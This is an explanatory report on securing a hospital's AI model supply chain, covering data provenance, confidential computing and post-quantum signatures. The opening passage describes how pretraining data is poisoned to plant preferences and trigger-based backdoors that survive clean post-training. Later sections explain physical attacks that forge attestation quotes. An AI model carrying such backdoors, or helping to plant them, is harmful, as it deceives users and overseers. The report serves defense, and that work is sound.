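Two studies from 2026 tested this and reached different results. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, this shifted the models' preference by about 19 percentage points before instruction tuning. After tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 points in the largest (1.3 billion).

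In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They planted backdoors in the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters. The backdoors survived clean post-training and were stronger in the larger models, which did as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned models.

The difference may come from what the attackers planted. A preference between companies could show up in any conversation, so ordinary training may weaken it. A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, so clean training is unlikely to remove it. Neither study used models close in size to the 70-billion-parameter model the hospital might download, so the risk for that model remains uncertain.

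Filters can remove some poisoned data, but Hu and colleagues point out that they would need to find nearly all of it. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter catches 90%, 250 remain. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image and caption datasets that looks for the patterns a group of poisoned examples must share to influence a model. It suppressed many kinds of attack in tests with 19 setups, but it also removed harmless examples from clean datasets. The paper calls such filtering a useful defense that doesn't guarantee protection.

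### Fresh web crawls

Language model developers take most of their text from web crawls, especially Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. When a crawler first visits a page, there is no hash of a trusted earlier version to check it against. A later visit doesn't help much, because a page can change completely for legitimate reasons. Crawls also have no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors, who can spot malicious changes.

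Graf and colleagues estimated how easily an attacker could get text into such a crawl by posting comments on other people's websites. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and replaced comments in stored copies, so as not to affect real sites. Then they ran the copies through the processing steps behind Dolma 3, a public training dataset:

- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- On those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when a program extracted the text.
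- Of the pages that still contained a planted comment, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these three fractions gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of all pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. They may need to try more, because some websites block automated comments in ways that a stored copy doesn't show.

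Developers could separate comments from the main text, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat recently added comments as riskier. A stricter filter could accept information only if many independent websites contain it, so an attacker would have to poison all of them. But this would also remove rare, correct information, which may be what a hospital most needs from a medical model.

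### Tracing, removal and retraining

Provenance records are most useful after somebody discovers poisoned data. Suppose the publisher of the public question list announces in June that one contributor had planted false answers for months. If the hospital's ledger records where each item came from, the staff can find the 312 questions from that contributor. If they also kept the signed root for each training run, they can tell which runs used those questions and which models those runs produced. Without these records, they would have to distrust the whole dataset and every model trained on it.

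The hospital then removes the 312 questions, signs a new root and repeats the fine-tuning from the original base model. Continuing to train the affected model on clean data would take less computation but be less reliable. When Souly and colleagues tried this with a poisoned model, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Other organizations may have built on the hospital's model, and they also need to know about the poisoned data. C2PA recommends that a fine-tuned model's credential list the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients. Developers can do the same for checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training, by listing the previous checkpoint and the data used since. Anyone with such a model can then look up whether it, or any model it was built on, was trained on the poisoned data.

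Retraining is practical for the hospital because fine-tuning takes relatively little computing power. The developer of a base model may have to start from scratch, as Graf and colleagues note. If the poisoned documents were part of a late addition to the data, the developer can go back to the last checkpoint before that addition. But developers usually shuffle their pretraining data, which spreads the poisoned documents over the whole run, so even an early checkpoint may have been trained on some of them.

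The hospital can trace a base model's data only if the developer discloses the sources. A few open projects do, including OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Graf and colleagues warn that this openness also helps attackers, who can test their text against the published filters before posting it. With most other models, the hospital has to rely on the developer to keep records of its sources and to announce any poisoned data it finds.

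## Trusted hardware and build environments

A signature on a model shows who published the files but gives no information about the machines that train and run the model. The hospital fine-tunes its model on GPU machines rented from a cloud company. An administrator at that company, or an intruder with the same rights, could copy patient messages from memory or alter the weights after the hospital's software had verified them. Similarly, package users can't see from outside whether a build platform isolates its builds as SLSA level 3 requires. Chip makers have added features that let remote customers check what software a machine is running.

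### Verified boot

When a server starts, it runs a series of programs, each of which loads the next. With verified boot, each program checks the signature on the next one before running it:

1. Code that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware checks the server's main firmware.
2. The firmware checks the boot loader, a small program that starts the operating system.
3. The boot loader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system.
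4. The kernel checks each driver, including the one for the GPU.

The GPU has its own processor and firmware, and code inside the chip checks the firmware before it runs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends verified boot, signed drivers and signed firmware for AI hardware.

The chain of checks has to start in the hardware because a program that an attacker controls can skip the checks it is supposed to make. Altered firmware, for example, could load an altered boot loader without warning. A signature check also accepts old versions with known flaws, unless the server records the lowest version it may run. And the checks happen only while programs load, so they don't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running kernel. Nor do they stop an attack like GPUThor, which the research computing consortium OSG (2026) says can change bits in GPU memory despite error correction.

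A customer who rents the server can't see whether the cloud company turned verified boot on. Servers can therefore also measure what they load, by adding the hash of each program to a protected register R before the program runs:

new R = H(old R ‖ H(program))

The sign ‖ joins the two values. An altered boot loader could enter a false hash for the kernel, but the firmware has already entered the boot loader's own hash, and software can't remove it without restarting the machine. R therefore has the expected final value only if the server loaded the expected programs in the expected order.

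### Trusted execution environments

The cloud company's administrators still control a server even if it started correctly. A trusted execution environment is a part of the machine that the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that behaves like a separate server, in this way. A VM protected like this is called a confidential VM.

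*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes confidential computing hardware that encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys the cloud company's software never holds, and that detects tampering with that memory. The hardware also produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a customer can check before sending any data.

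The hospital does most of its computation on GPUs, so they need the same protection. According to NVIDIA (2025), its Hopper and Blackwell generations support confidential computing. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, and on machines with several Blackwell GPUs it can also encrypt the links between them.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that a Kubernetes administrator can still open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine (VM) and read the data there. Their system gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own check, and it turns off the functions that copy the VM's memory to a file. In their tests, this caused no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential VM.

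### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is the exchange in which a machine proves its state to someone elsewhere. Suppose the hospital encrypts its 100,000 training items before uploading them and keeps the key on a server of its own. It also builds the virtual machine's image (the operating system, packages and training program) and records the measurement that the image should produce. With Intel TDX and an NVIDIA GPU, the exchange could go as follows:

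1. The cloud company starts the virtual machine, and Intel's protected module in the processor measures the image.
2. The virtual machine generates a key pair and asks the hospital for the data key. The hospital sends back a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The virtual machine passes the nonce to the GPU, which puts it in a report on its firmware and settings. The GPU signs the report with a key that it created when it started, and a permanent identity key inside the chip vouches for that key.
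4. Software in the virtual machine checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that nobody has revoked them. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.
5. The virtual machine requests a report on itself, which also covers the nonce, its public key and the result of the GPU check. An Intel program in a protected area of the same server checks that the processor produced this report and signs it. The signed version is called a quote.
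6. The hospital checks Intel's certificates, the signature, the nonce and the measurements. If everything matches, it encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

The nonce prevents the cloud company from sending an old quote from a machine that has since changed. Because the quote covers the public key, an intruder on the network can't substitute another key and receive the data. The hospital can rely on the GPU check in step 4 because the program that runs it is part of the measured image. If an administrator had changed that program, the measurement in step 6 would differ and the hospital would not release its key.

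The expected measurement, like a pinned hash, can belong to a bad version. If the engineers had included the malicious LiteLLM release in their image, the machine would have passed the check and the malware would have received the patient data.

A check can also fail for a harmless reason. NVIDIA explains that Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working normally. This changes the measurements, and older drivers didn't recognize the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU could fail attestation. The hospital should still withhold the key until someone finds the cause, because an attacker could exploit an exception for "repaired" GPUs.

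### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the slowdown differ widely:

| Measurement | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, inference | H100 (Hopper) | 4% to 8% |
| Schambach and colleagues, inference with NVIDIA's serving software | One H200 (Hopper) | 35% with 64 requests at a time, 63% with one |
| Asad and Grunseid, inference after tuning | B200 (Blackwell) | About 1% to 3% |
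| Asad and Grunseid, inference with unmodified software | B200 | 30% to 40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10% to 13% |

The lowest overhead figures come from Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in reporting low overhead. But Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, also found modest overhead. Asad and Grunseid explain that large overheads arise from sending data and commands to the GPU through encrypted channels, while the GPU calculates at almost full speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of overhead.

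In Asad and Grunseid's test, sending the GPU one command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. Their simulated language model needed about 181 commands for each step of generating text. When the processor sent them one by one, a step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode as without it. When the software bundled the whole step into a single command, the step took only 4% longer. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how engineers configure the serving software.

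The slowdown also depends on the task. Asad and Grunseid found that a model running on eight GPUs slowed by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they read the input. A program that sorts messages is closer to the first case. It reads a whole message and returns a label of a few words. The hospital may be able to avoid this slowdown by using one GPU, since its 140 GB model would fit in the 183 GB of usable memory on a B200. A compressed model with 72 billion parameters lost less than 1% of its speed on a single tuned B200.

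Fine-tuning on several GPUs requires them to exchange data. A run that normally takes ten hours on eight B200s would take about an hour longer, or more than two hours longer with FP8, a less precise number format for which the measured slowdown was 24%. That delay seems acceptable for patient messages, but a developer that spends months training a model may decide otherwise.

### Recording the whole model lifecycle

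A quote describes one machine, while a model usually passes through several, from data preparation to deployment. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system from Intel Labs that joins the records of these stages:

1. Before a stage begins, a program that runs beside it hashes every input and checks the results against known good values in a transparency log.
2. The stage runs inside a trusted execution environment, while the program records the software, the settings and the changes to the data or weights.
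3. At the end, the program hashes the outputs and signs the whole record with a key generated inside the environment.
4. The signed record includes the hash of the record for each input and goes into the log, which is a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor.

The record of the hospital's fine-tuned model would contain the hashes of the records for the base model and the training data, so an auditor could follow them back and notice if a contractor had skipped a stage or used different data. The prototype protected the fine-tuning of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and of a model that ranks search results. It added less than 8% to training time, mostly from writing the records. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary, and their prototype did not include the GPU's own attestation.

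*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 to produce evidence for preprocessing, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference. An auditor can combine this evidence, for example by pairing a report showing that a model came from certain data with one showing that the same model gave a certain answer.

Large datasets posed a problem because they stay on an unprotected disk and training programs read them in random order. Someone who controls the disk could swap examples between one reading and the next. The system therefore hashes each example as it enters protected memory and multiplies the results together, keeping the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime p:

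dataset value = h(example 1) × h(example 2) × … × h(example n) mod p

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the value depends on which examples the program read, not on their order. Computing it took about 2.4 milliseconds per example, or four minutes for one pass through the hospital's 100,000 examples. The hospital doesn't need this method, though. Its 100 megabytes of data fit in protected memory, so one ordinary hash at the start is enough.

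Producing the evidence slowed fine-tuning by at most 2.27%, on top of the slowdown from confidential computing. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 268.8 minutes to fine-tune on about 52,000 examples held in memory, compared with 268.3 minutes without the evidence. The slowdown was far larger for a single answer, which took 43 seconds with proof instead of 15, mainly because the system first had to hash the model. When the researchers spread this work over a session of 50 questions, it added 29 seconds to the 227 the session otherwise took.

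Some projects record the same kinds of facts without special hardware. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), for instance, lists what a developer can sign and tie to the model's hash, including the dataset version, training code, lockfile, random seeds, GPU type and a hash of the training log. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), the training platform writes the record and doesn't let customers run their own code, so they can't falsify the record. But customers still have to trust the platform's operator, and a customer such as a hospital couldn't use its own training script. *AIBoMGen* leaves trusted hardware as a later addition.

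### Changes after the measurement

Most of this evidence shares a weakness because the hardware measures software only when it loads. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in PyTorch could replace the weights in memory after the program has hashed them, and the quote would still look right. A provider's software could also send a request to a smaller, cheaper model than the one the customer chose.

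In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap with a monitor inside the confidential VM. Their tool rewrites the machine learning program so that nearly every write to memory outside temporary storage, and every jump to an address the program calculates while running, first goes through the monitor. If code that doesn't belong to the requested operation tries to change the result, the monitor marks the run as invalid. The final quote covers the input, the output and this mark.

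On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. These are simple classifiers, and the prototype doesn't show how much the checks would slow a large language model on a GPU. For now, the hospital has to limit such attacks by patching its libraries and keeping unnecessary programs out of the image.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments. In each, a person with access to the server placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory, where it could observe or alter the traffic.

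Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing less than 50 euros to access protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. SecurityWeek reported that it extracted the attestation key of a server with SGX within 45 minutes. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory.

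In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap to servers with the newer DDR5 memory, again for less than $1,000. On a fully updated machine, they extracted a key that Intel's attestation depends on, which also broke TDX, and they took signing keys from a confidential VM on a recent AMD processor. They could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and so pass the GPU check while running the work unprotected.

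An attacker who obtains one server's attestation key can use it elsewhere to sign a false quote containing the measurement and nonce that the hospital expects. The quote would pass the checks on the hospital's server, which would then send the data key to a computer that doesn't protect the data.

| Attack | Access needed | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The server's motherboard | Secrecy of protected memory on Intel and AMD; on Intel SGX, the attacker could also change it |
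| WireTap | The server's memory modules | Intel SGX attestation |
| TEE.fail | The server's memory modules and control of its operating system | Intel SGX and TDX attestation, the secrecy of AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's attestation where it relied on TDX |

Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. Intel said it would not list Battering RAM and WireTap in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to encryption that always scrambles the same data in the same way, which let designers protect far more memory than before. An update can't change this because the encryption is part of the hardware. Intel says an optional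 integrity mode on some newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

The companies are right that their documents had excluded such attacks, Intel's since 2021. But customers often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud company, whose staff can open the server. KU Leuven mentions maintenance workers and government surveillance as possible routes, and says the attack leaves no trace.

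The hospital can reduce the risk by releasing its key only to a list of processors that it knows are in a secure data center. Chuang and colleagues report that several services had begun using such lists or location checks, and Intel says platform owners can show during attestation which machines are theirs. The hospital must then rely on the data center's locks and staff, but it remains protected against remote intruders, other customers and administrators without physical access to the hardware.

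### Zero trust

Attestation checks the state of one machine before it receives a key. The hospital also has to decide who may reach its other systems, such as the store of patient messages. The NSA recommends a zero trust architecture. In a traditional network, a firewall keeps strangers out, and machines inside often accept requests from one another with few further checks. Under zero trust, the system authenticates every request and checks whether the sender may make it, regardless of where the sender is on the network.

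Suppose the fine-tuning job asks the hospital's storage server for the training messages. The server would:

- verify a short-lived certificate that identifies the job;
- confirm that the job's machine has recently passed attestation;
- look up whether this job may read this dataset, and refuse any attempt to change it;
- send the data over an encrypted connection and log the request.

A request from a laptop in the hospital's own offices would fail if the user had no permission to read the messages. An intruder who took over the hospital's package server would not gain access to patient data just because the server was inside the network.

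Separate networks are still useful as an additional barrier. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends managing AI hardware over a separate network with its own authentication and auditing, so that an intruder who reaches the training machines can't simply open the tools that update their firmware.

Zero trust makes the service that issues identities critical. If it stops working, legitimate jobs can't read their data, and an attacker who controls it can impersonate any job. Authentication also doesn't help much when an attacker takes over a legitimate program, as happened in TanStack's release workflow, because the program's requests carry a valid identity. The hospital can limit the damage by giving each program only the access it needs. For example, the server that sorts new messages has to read the model and the incoming messages, but it doesn't need to read the training data or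 write to the model's folder.

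## Moving to quantum-resistant signatures

Most signatures that protect the hospital's system, from Sigstore's certificates to a GPU's attestation report, use mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. No such computer is known to exist, but the US government wants to move its own systems to new algorithms by the early 2030s. In 2026, AI models also began to find weaknesses in both old and new cryptography.

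### What a quantum computer would break

In the small RSA example from the beginning, the public number was 3233, and anyone who factors it can work out the private key. One way to factor it is to divide successive powers of 3 by 3233 and look at the remainders, which repeat every 260 steps. Half of 260 is 130, and 3^130 leaves the remainder 794. The numbers on either side of 794 each share a factor with 3233, since 793 = 13 × 61 and 795 = 15 × 53.

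The cycle for a real RSA key is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could find the cycle's length efficiently. A variant of his method recovers the private keys of ECDSA and Ed25519, which use elliptic curves. Longer keys slow the attack only modestly, and NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) rules them out as a solution. The agency doesn't know when a quantum computer capable of these attacks will exist, and experts disagree about the timing.

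Hash functions have no such cycle to exploit. The best general quantum method for finding an input that produces a given SHA-256 hash needs around 2^128 steps, which is out of reach. Pinned hashes, lockfiles and hash trees should therefore remain secure, although the NSA requires the longer SHA-384 or SHA-512 for its most sensitive systems.

### Files that must stay verifiable for years

A signature has to resist forgery for as long as anyone relies on it. If the hospital installs a package this week and replaces it next month, a quantum computer in 2036 is no threat to that installation. But the hospital may keep an old model for ten years, in case a patient sues over a message the model sorted wrongly. If a quantum computer can forge the signature by then, a valid signature will no longer prove that the stored file is the original.

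Sigstore's short-lived keys don't protect its signatures from quantum attacks. The workflow discards its private key after signing, but the matching public key stays in the public log, where a future attacker with a quantum computer could use it to recover the private key. The attacker would also need a log entry from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, but could forge one after recovering the log's own key. Only someone who had saved an earlier root of the log's hash tree could show that the entry was false.

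The hospital can preserve its evidence by checking the old signature now, while it can still be trusted, and then signing the same manifest with a quantum-resistant key. It can also keep its own record of the model's hash where an attacker can't change it.

Firmware is harder to protect, because the code that checks its signature often can't be updated. If a hospital's server hardware accepts only ECDSA signatures, the hospital has to keep using them until it replaces the server. The NSA therefore treats firmware signing as more urgent than other uses.

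### The replacements

ML-DSA is the general-purpose replacement for today's signature schemes. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding certain short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. This seems to be hard even for a quantum computer. ML-DSA signatures are much larger than today's, and cryptographers have studied lattice problems for less time than they have studied factoring.

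LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions. To sign one digit d between 0 and 255, the publisher hashes a secret value d times to get the signature. The public key is the same secret hashed 255 times, so the hospital hashes the signature another 255 − d times and compares the result with the public key. Anyone could turn a signature on 40 into one on 41 by hashing once more, so the publisher also signs a checksum that falls when the digits rise. To forge a signature, an attacker would then have to run the hash function backward.

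Each such key can safely sign only once. After two signatures, an attacker can combine the lower values from both and forge a signature on a third message. LMS and XMSS therefore put many one-time keys in a hash tree and publish its root as the public key. The signer has to keep a record of which keys it has used, which is why cryptographers call these schemes stateful. If the hospital restored its signing machine from yesterday's backup, the machine could reuse keys it had already used today. NSA advises keeping this record in dedicated hardware and designing backups so that no key can be reused.

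SLH-DSA also relies on hash functions, but it has so many keys that the signer doesn't have to track which ones it has used. However, signing is slow, and the signatures are the largest of the group.

| Scheme | Size of one signature | Main drawback | Allowed for signing software in US national security systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, for comparison | 64 bytes | A quantum computer could forge it | No |
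| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | Large, and relies on newer mathematics | Yes |
| LMS, with about a million signatures per key | 1,140 bytes | Reusing a one-time key allows forgery | Yes |
| XMSS, with about a million signatures per key | 2,820 bytes | Reusing a one-time key allows forgery | Yes |
| SLH-DSA | 7,856 to 49,856 bytes | Very large and slow to sign | No |

The LMS figure is for the version the NSA recommends, which shortens SHA-256 hashes to 192 bits. The XMSS figure is for full SHA-256 hashes.

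### Signing a billion records

An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, which is negligible beside 140 GB of model weights. A package's Sigstore record contains at least three signatures (on the statement, the certificate and the log entry) and a 2,592-byte public key. Together these take up about 16 KB, compared with about 256 bytes for elliptic curves. Records for all 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted would take up about 190 MB.

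Datasets are different because they can have billions of small items. Signing a billion records one by one would add

1,000,000,000 × 4,627 bytes ≈ 4.6 TB

of signatures, compared with 64 GB for Ed25519. If each record were a kilobyte, like the hospital's messages, the signatures would take up more than four times as much space as the data. Signing the root of one hash tree over all the records instead takes 4,627 bytes, and the hospital can recompute the tree from the records whenever it checks them.

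The saving shrinks if people receive records one at a time, because each record then needs a proof of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A billion proofs take up almost a terabyte. It also makes sense to sign some entries individually. The nurse who corrects a label in the hospital's ledger should sign that change personally, but a thousand such signatures would add only 4.6 MB.

### CNSA 2.0

The NSA's list of approved algorithms is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, or CNSA 2.0. It applies to national security systems, which NSA (2022) describes as networks that contain classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence activities. Companies that sell products for these systems must follow it too. The agency doesn't require anyone else to follow it, so an ordinary hospital can use other algorithms.

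CNSA 2.0 allows ML-DSA-87, LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware. It does not allow SLH-DSA for any use, nor the variants of LMS and XMSS that stack several trees to allow more signatures. The NSA suggests ML-DSA where many machines sign independently or where a single LMS or XMSS key would run out of signatures.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Software and firmware signing should support CNSA 2.0 and prefer it |
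| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must comply |
| December 31, 2030 | Operators must have phased out equipment and services that can't support CNSA 2.0. The NSA's original schedule also sets 2030 as the year when software and firmware signing must use nothing else |
| December 31, 2031 | All national security systems must use CNSA 2.0 |

The NSA can grant exceptions, and some product types have their own schedules. Stern (2026) gives the same default dates of 2027, 2030 and 2031 in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, a set of slides from March.

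Product testing follows a slightly different schedule. Commercial security products for these systems must pass an evaluation by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). According to atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, NIAP will keep accepting products that meet only the older CNSA 1.0 until the end of 2027, but at lower priority. From January 1, 2028, it will accept a product only if every cryptographic function complies with CNSA 2.0. So a vendor could enter evaluation next year with a product that agencies would need an exception to buy.

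Other parts of the government have similar deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* reports that an order President Trump signed in June requires federal agencies to switch their most important systems to quantum-resistant digital signatures by the end of 2031. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* sets the same deadline for all the department's systems, including those that don't count as national security systems, so even a military hospital would have to switch.

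### Who has moved

On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, its list of actions includes inventorying signatures and firmware checks, and replacing hardware where necessary. Buyers should also choose equipment with enough memory and processing power for later algorithms.

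Hardware vendors could start early because validated LMS and XMSS implementations were already on sale in 2024. The NSA expected some long-lived firmware checks to use them in 2025. But in March 2026 Stern was still asking vendors to commit to transition plans and ensure that all new hardware could at least be upgraded. By the end of 2026, every product profile the NSA writes is supposed to require quantum-resistant updates.

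Sigstore, OMS, PyPI and npm do not seem to have announced dates for dropping elliptic-curve signatures. Sigstore would have to do much of the work, because PyPI's attestations, npm's provenance and OMS signatures made with Sigstore all depend on its certification authority and log. npm would also have to replace the key it uses to sign every package. A publisher that signs models with its own key can switch sooner if its users have software that can verify the new signatures.

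Encryption Consulting, which sells advice on moving to quantum-resistant signatures, says the usual bottleneck is verification. A publisher can already sign a file with ML-DSA, but most platforms don't recognize the signature. Publishers therefore make two signatures, one with an older algorithm and one with ML-DSA. A standard for combining both in a single certificate format was still a draft in 2026.

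### What breaks when algorithms change

Signing a file with both ECDSA and ML-DSA protects the hospital from quantum forgery only if its software requires the ML-DSA signature. If the software accepts either one, an attacker with a quantum computer can delete the ML-DSA signature, forge the ECDSA signature and deliver an altered model. Once the software requires ML-DSA, however, it will reject every older file that nobody has signed again.

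Stern shows why a partial switch to quantum-resistant cryptography does little for signatures. When 99% of the computers on a network support quantum-resistant encryption, about 98% of the network's connections are safe, because both ends have to support it (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98). But when 99% of the computers on a network of 10,000 have switched to quantum-resistant signatures, an attacker could still impersonate the other 100 to everyone else. The network becomes secure only when the old credentials expire or are revoked.

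The change also has to happen before attackers can forge the old signatures. Under The Update Framework, for example, a package manager accepts a new list of root keys only if the holders of the old keys signed it. A computer that has been in storage since 2026 might not receive the new list until after attackers can forge those signatures, and it could no longer tell a genuine list from a false one. Somebody would have to install the new keys some other way.

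Larger keys and signatures can also exceed limits in existing designs. NSA gives an example from encryption. In IKEv2, a protocol for setting up encrypted network links, the public key of the new key-exchange method is too large for the opening message. The workaround is to do a smaller key exchange first and use it to protect the larger key when it is sent.

### Weaknesses found by AI models

HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a future standard, is the only signature scheme that an AI model is publicly known to have seriously weakened. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's researchers found the attack with Claude Mythos Preview. The attack runs in a few hours on a weaker version of HAWK, and no production system was affected. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that outsiders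 can easily check the attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice.

In a result from November 30, unreleased Claude models found a quantum method that is faster than earlier ones at solving some of the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the new standard for exchanging keys. The result is only theoretical so far, because the method is still slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use, according to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Two days after the result, the NSA was still recommending both standards.

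OpenAI and Anthropic say that the weaknesses they announced in December, in cryptography already in use, are unrelated to these lattice results and don't affect the new standards. They have not disclosed:

- which algorithms are weak, and whether these include RSA, ECDSA or Ed25519;
- how much computing power an attack would need, and whether it would need a quantum computer;
- how the models found the weaknesses, and exactly when.

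The companies recommend moving to the new standards, which replace RSA and elliptic curves, so the weakness is probably in one of those families. The investor Nic Carter suggested something similar in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), before the companies made their statement. His other guess, that the NSA was worried about lattices, is less likely given that statement. A weakness in elliptic curves might eventually let attackers forge Sigstore's records without a quantum computer, while a weakness only in RSA would leave much of package signing unaffected.

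Otto quotes the NSA and two other US government offices as saying that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That wording leaves open a limited threat or a later one. OpenAI and Anthropic are bringing forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, and will migrate critical systems earlier.

Because there are doubts about both old and new algorithms, the hospital could require two signatures on its own model, one of each kind, and load the model only if both are valid. An attacker would then have to break both schemes. The NSA doesn't require such combinations in national security systems. It argued in 2024 that more products fail because of faulty implementation than because of weak algorithms, so added complexity can reduce security. This objection is strong for network protocols, where both sides have to agree on a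 combination, but weaker for a file with two separate signatures.

SLH-DSA would suit the second signature well. Even at almost 50 KB, the signature is tiny compared with the model, and the hospital signs new models so rarely that slow signing doesn't matter. The security of SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, which the hospital already has to trust for its manifests and lockfiles. If the hospital's OMS tool can't use SLH-DSA, a separate program can sign the manifest.

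## What the NSA and partner agencies ask for each component

Since 2024, the NSA and its partner agencies have published four documents that together cover every component of the hospital's system. They recommend many of the mechanisms described so far, including hashes, signatures, provenance records and trusted hardware. The recommendations are not legally binding, but the hospital can use them to check its own work and decide what to demand from suppliers.

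### The four documents

The series began in April 2024 with the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The NSA wrote it with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organizations that run an AI system somebody else developed, on their own premises or in a private cloud. The NSA had defense contractors and the owners of national security systems in mind, but most of the advice suits the hospital because it also runs somebody else's model.

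The same agencies, except Canada's, published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. Its intended readers include defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes hospitals. The guidance encourages organizations to adopt its practices but doesn't require them to (NSA, 2025).

The 2026 supply chain guidance began as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025). The directorate, the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published a revised version in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The NSA was the only US agency to sign. The guidance is for anyone who develops or deploys AI, including organizations that outsource everything except their training data.

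The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) at the end of April, with the NSA, CISA and the agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as co-authors. The guidance covers AI agents, which plan and act with little human intervention. NSA (2026) again only encourages organizations to adopt the measures.

### What the March 2026 revision added

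The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a short summary of the changes, lists several new sections that advise organizations to quarantine and test outside data before it enters internal systems, test whether models perform as expected, and revise their risk management.

The revised text also contains requests that the summary doesn't mention. Organizations should keep a registry of approved model versions, obtain bills of materials for their software and AI systems, and make sure suppliers report security incidents. The original named only checksums and signatures as integrity checks for software, and the revision adds provenance.

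The original also cited research in which around 25% of organizations had been victims of data poisoning, and a survey in which around 65% had suffered an AI-related data leak. The revision replaces these figures with "several" and "the majority". The agencies gave no reason for the change, but the hospital shouldn't quote the older figures as their current position.

### The requests applied to the hospital

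The table combines the four documents. It follows the six components of the supply chain guidance and adds a row for AI agents.

| Component | What the agencies ask | What meets the request | What the hospital could show |
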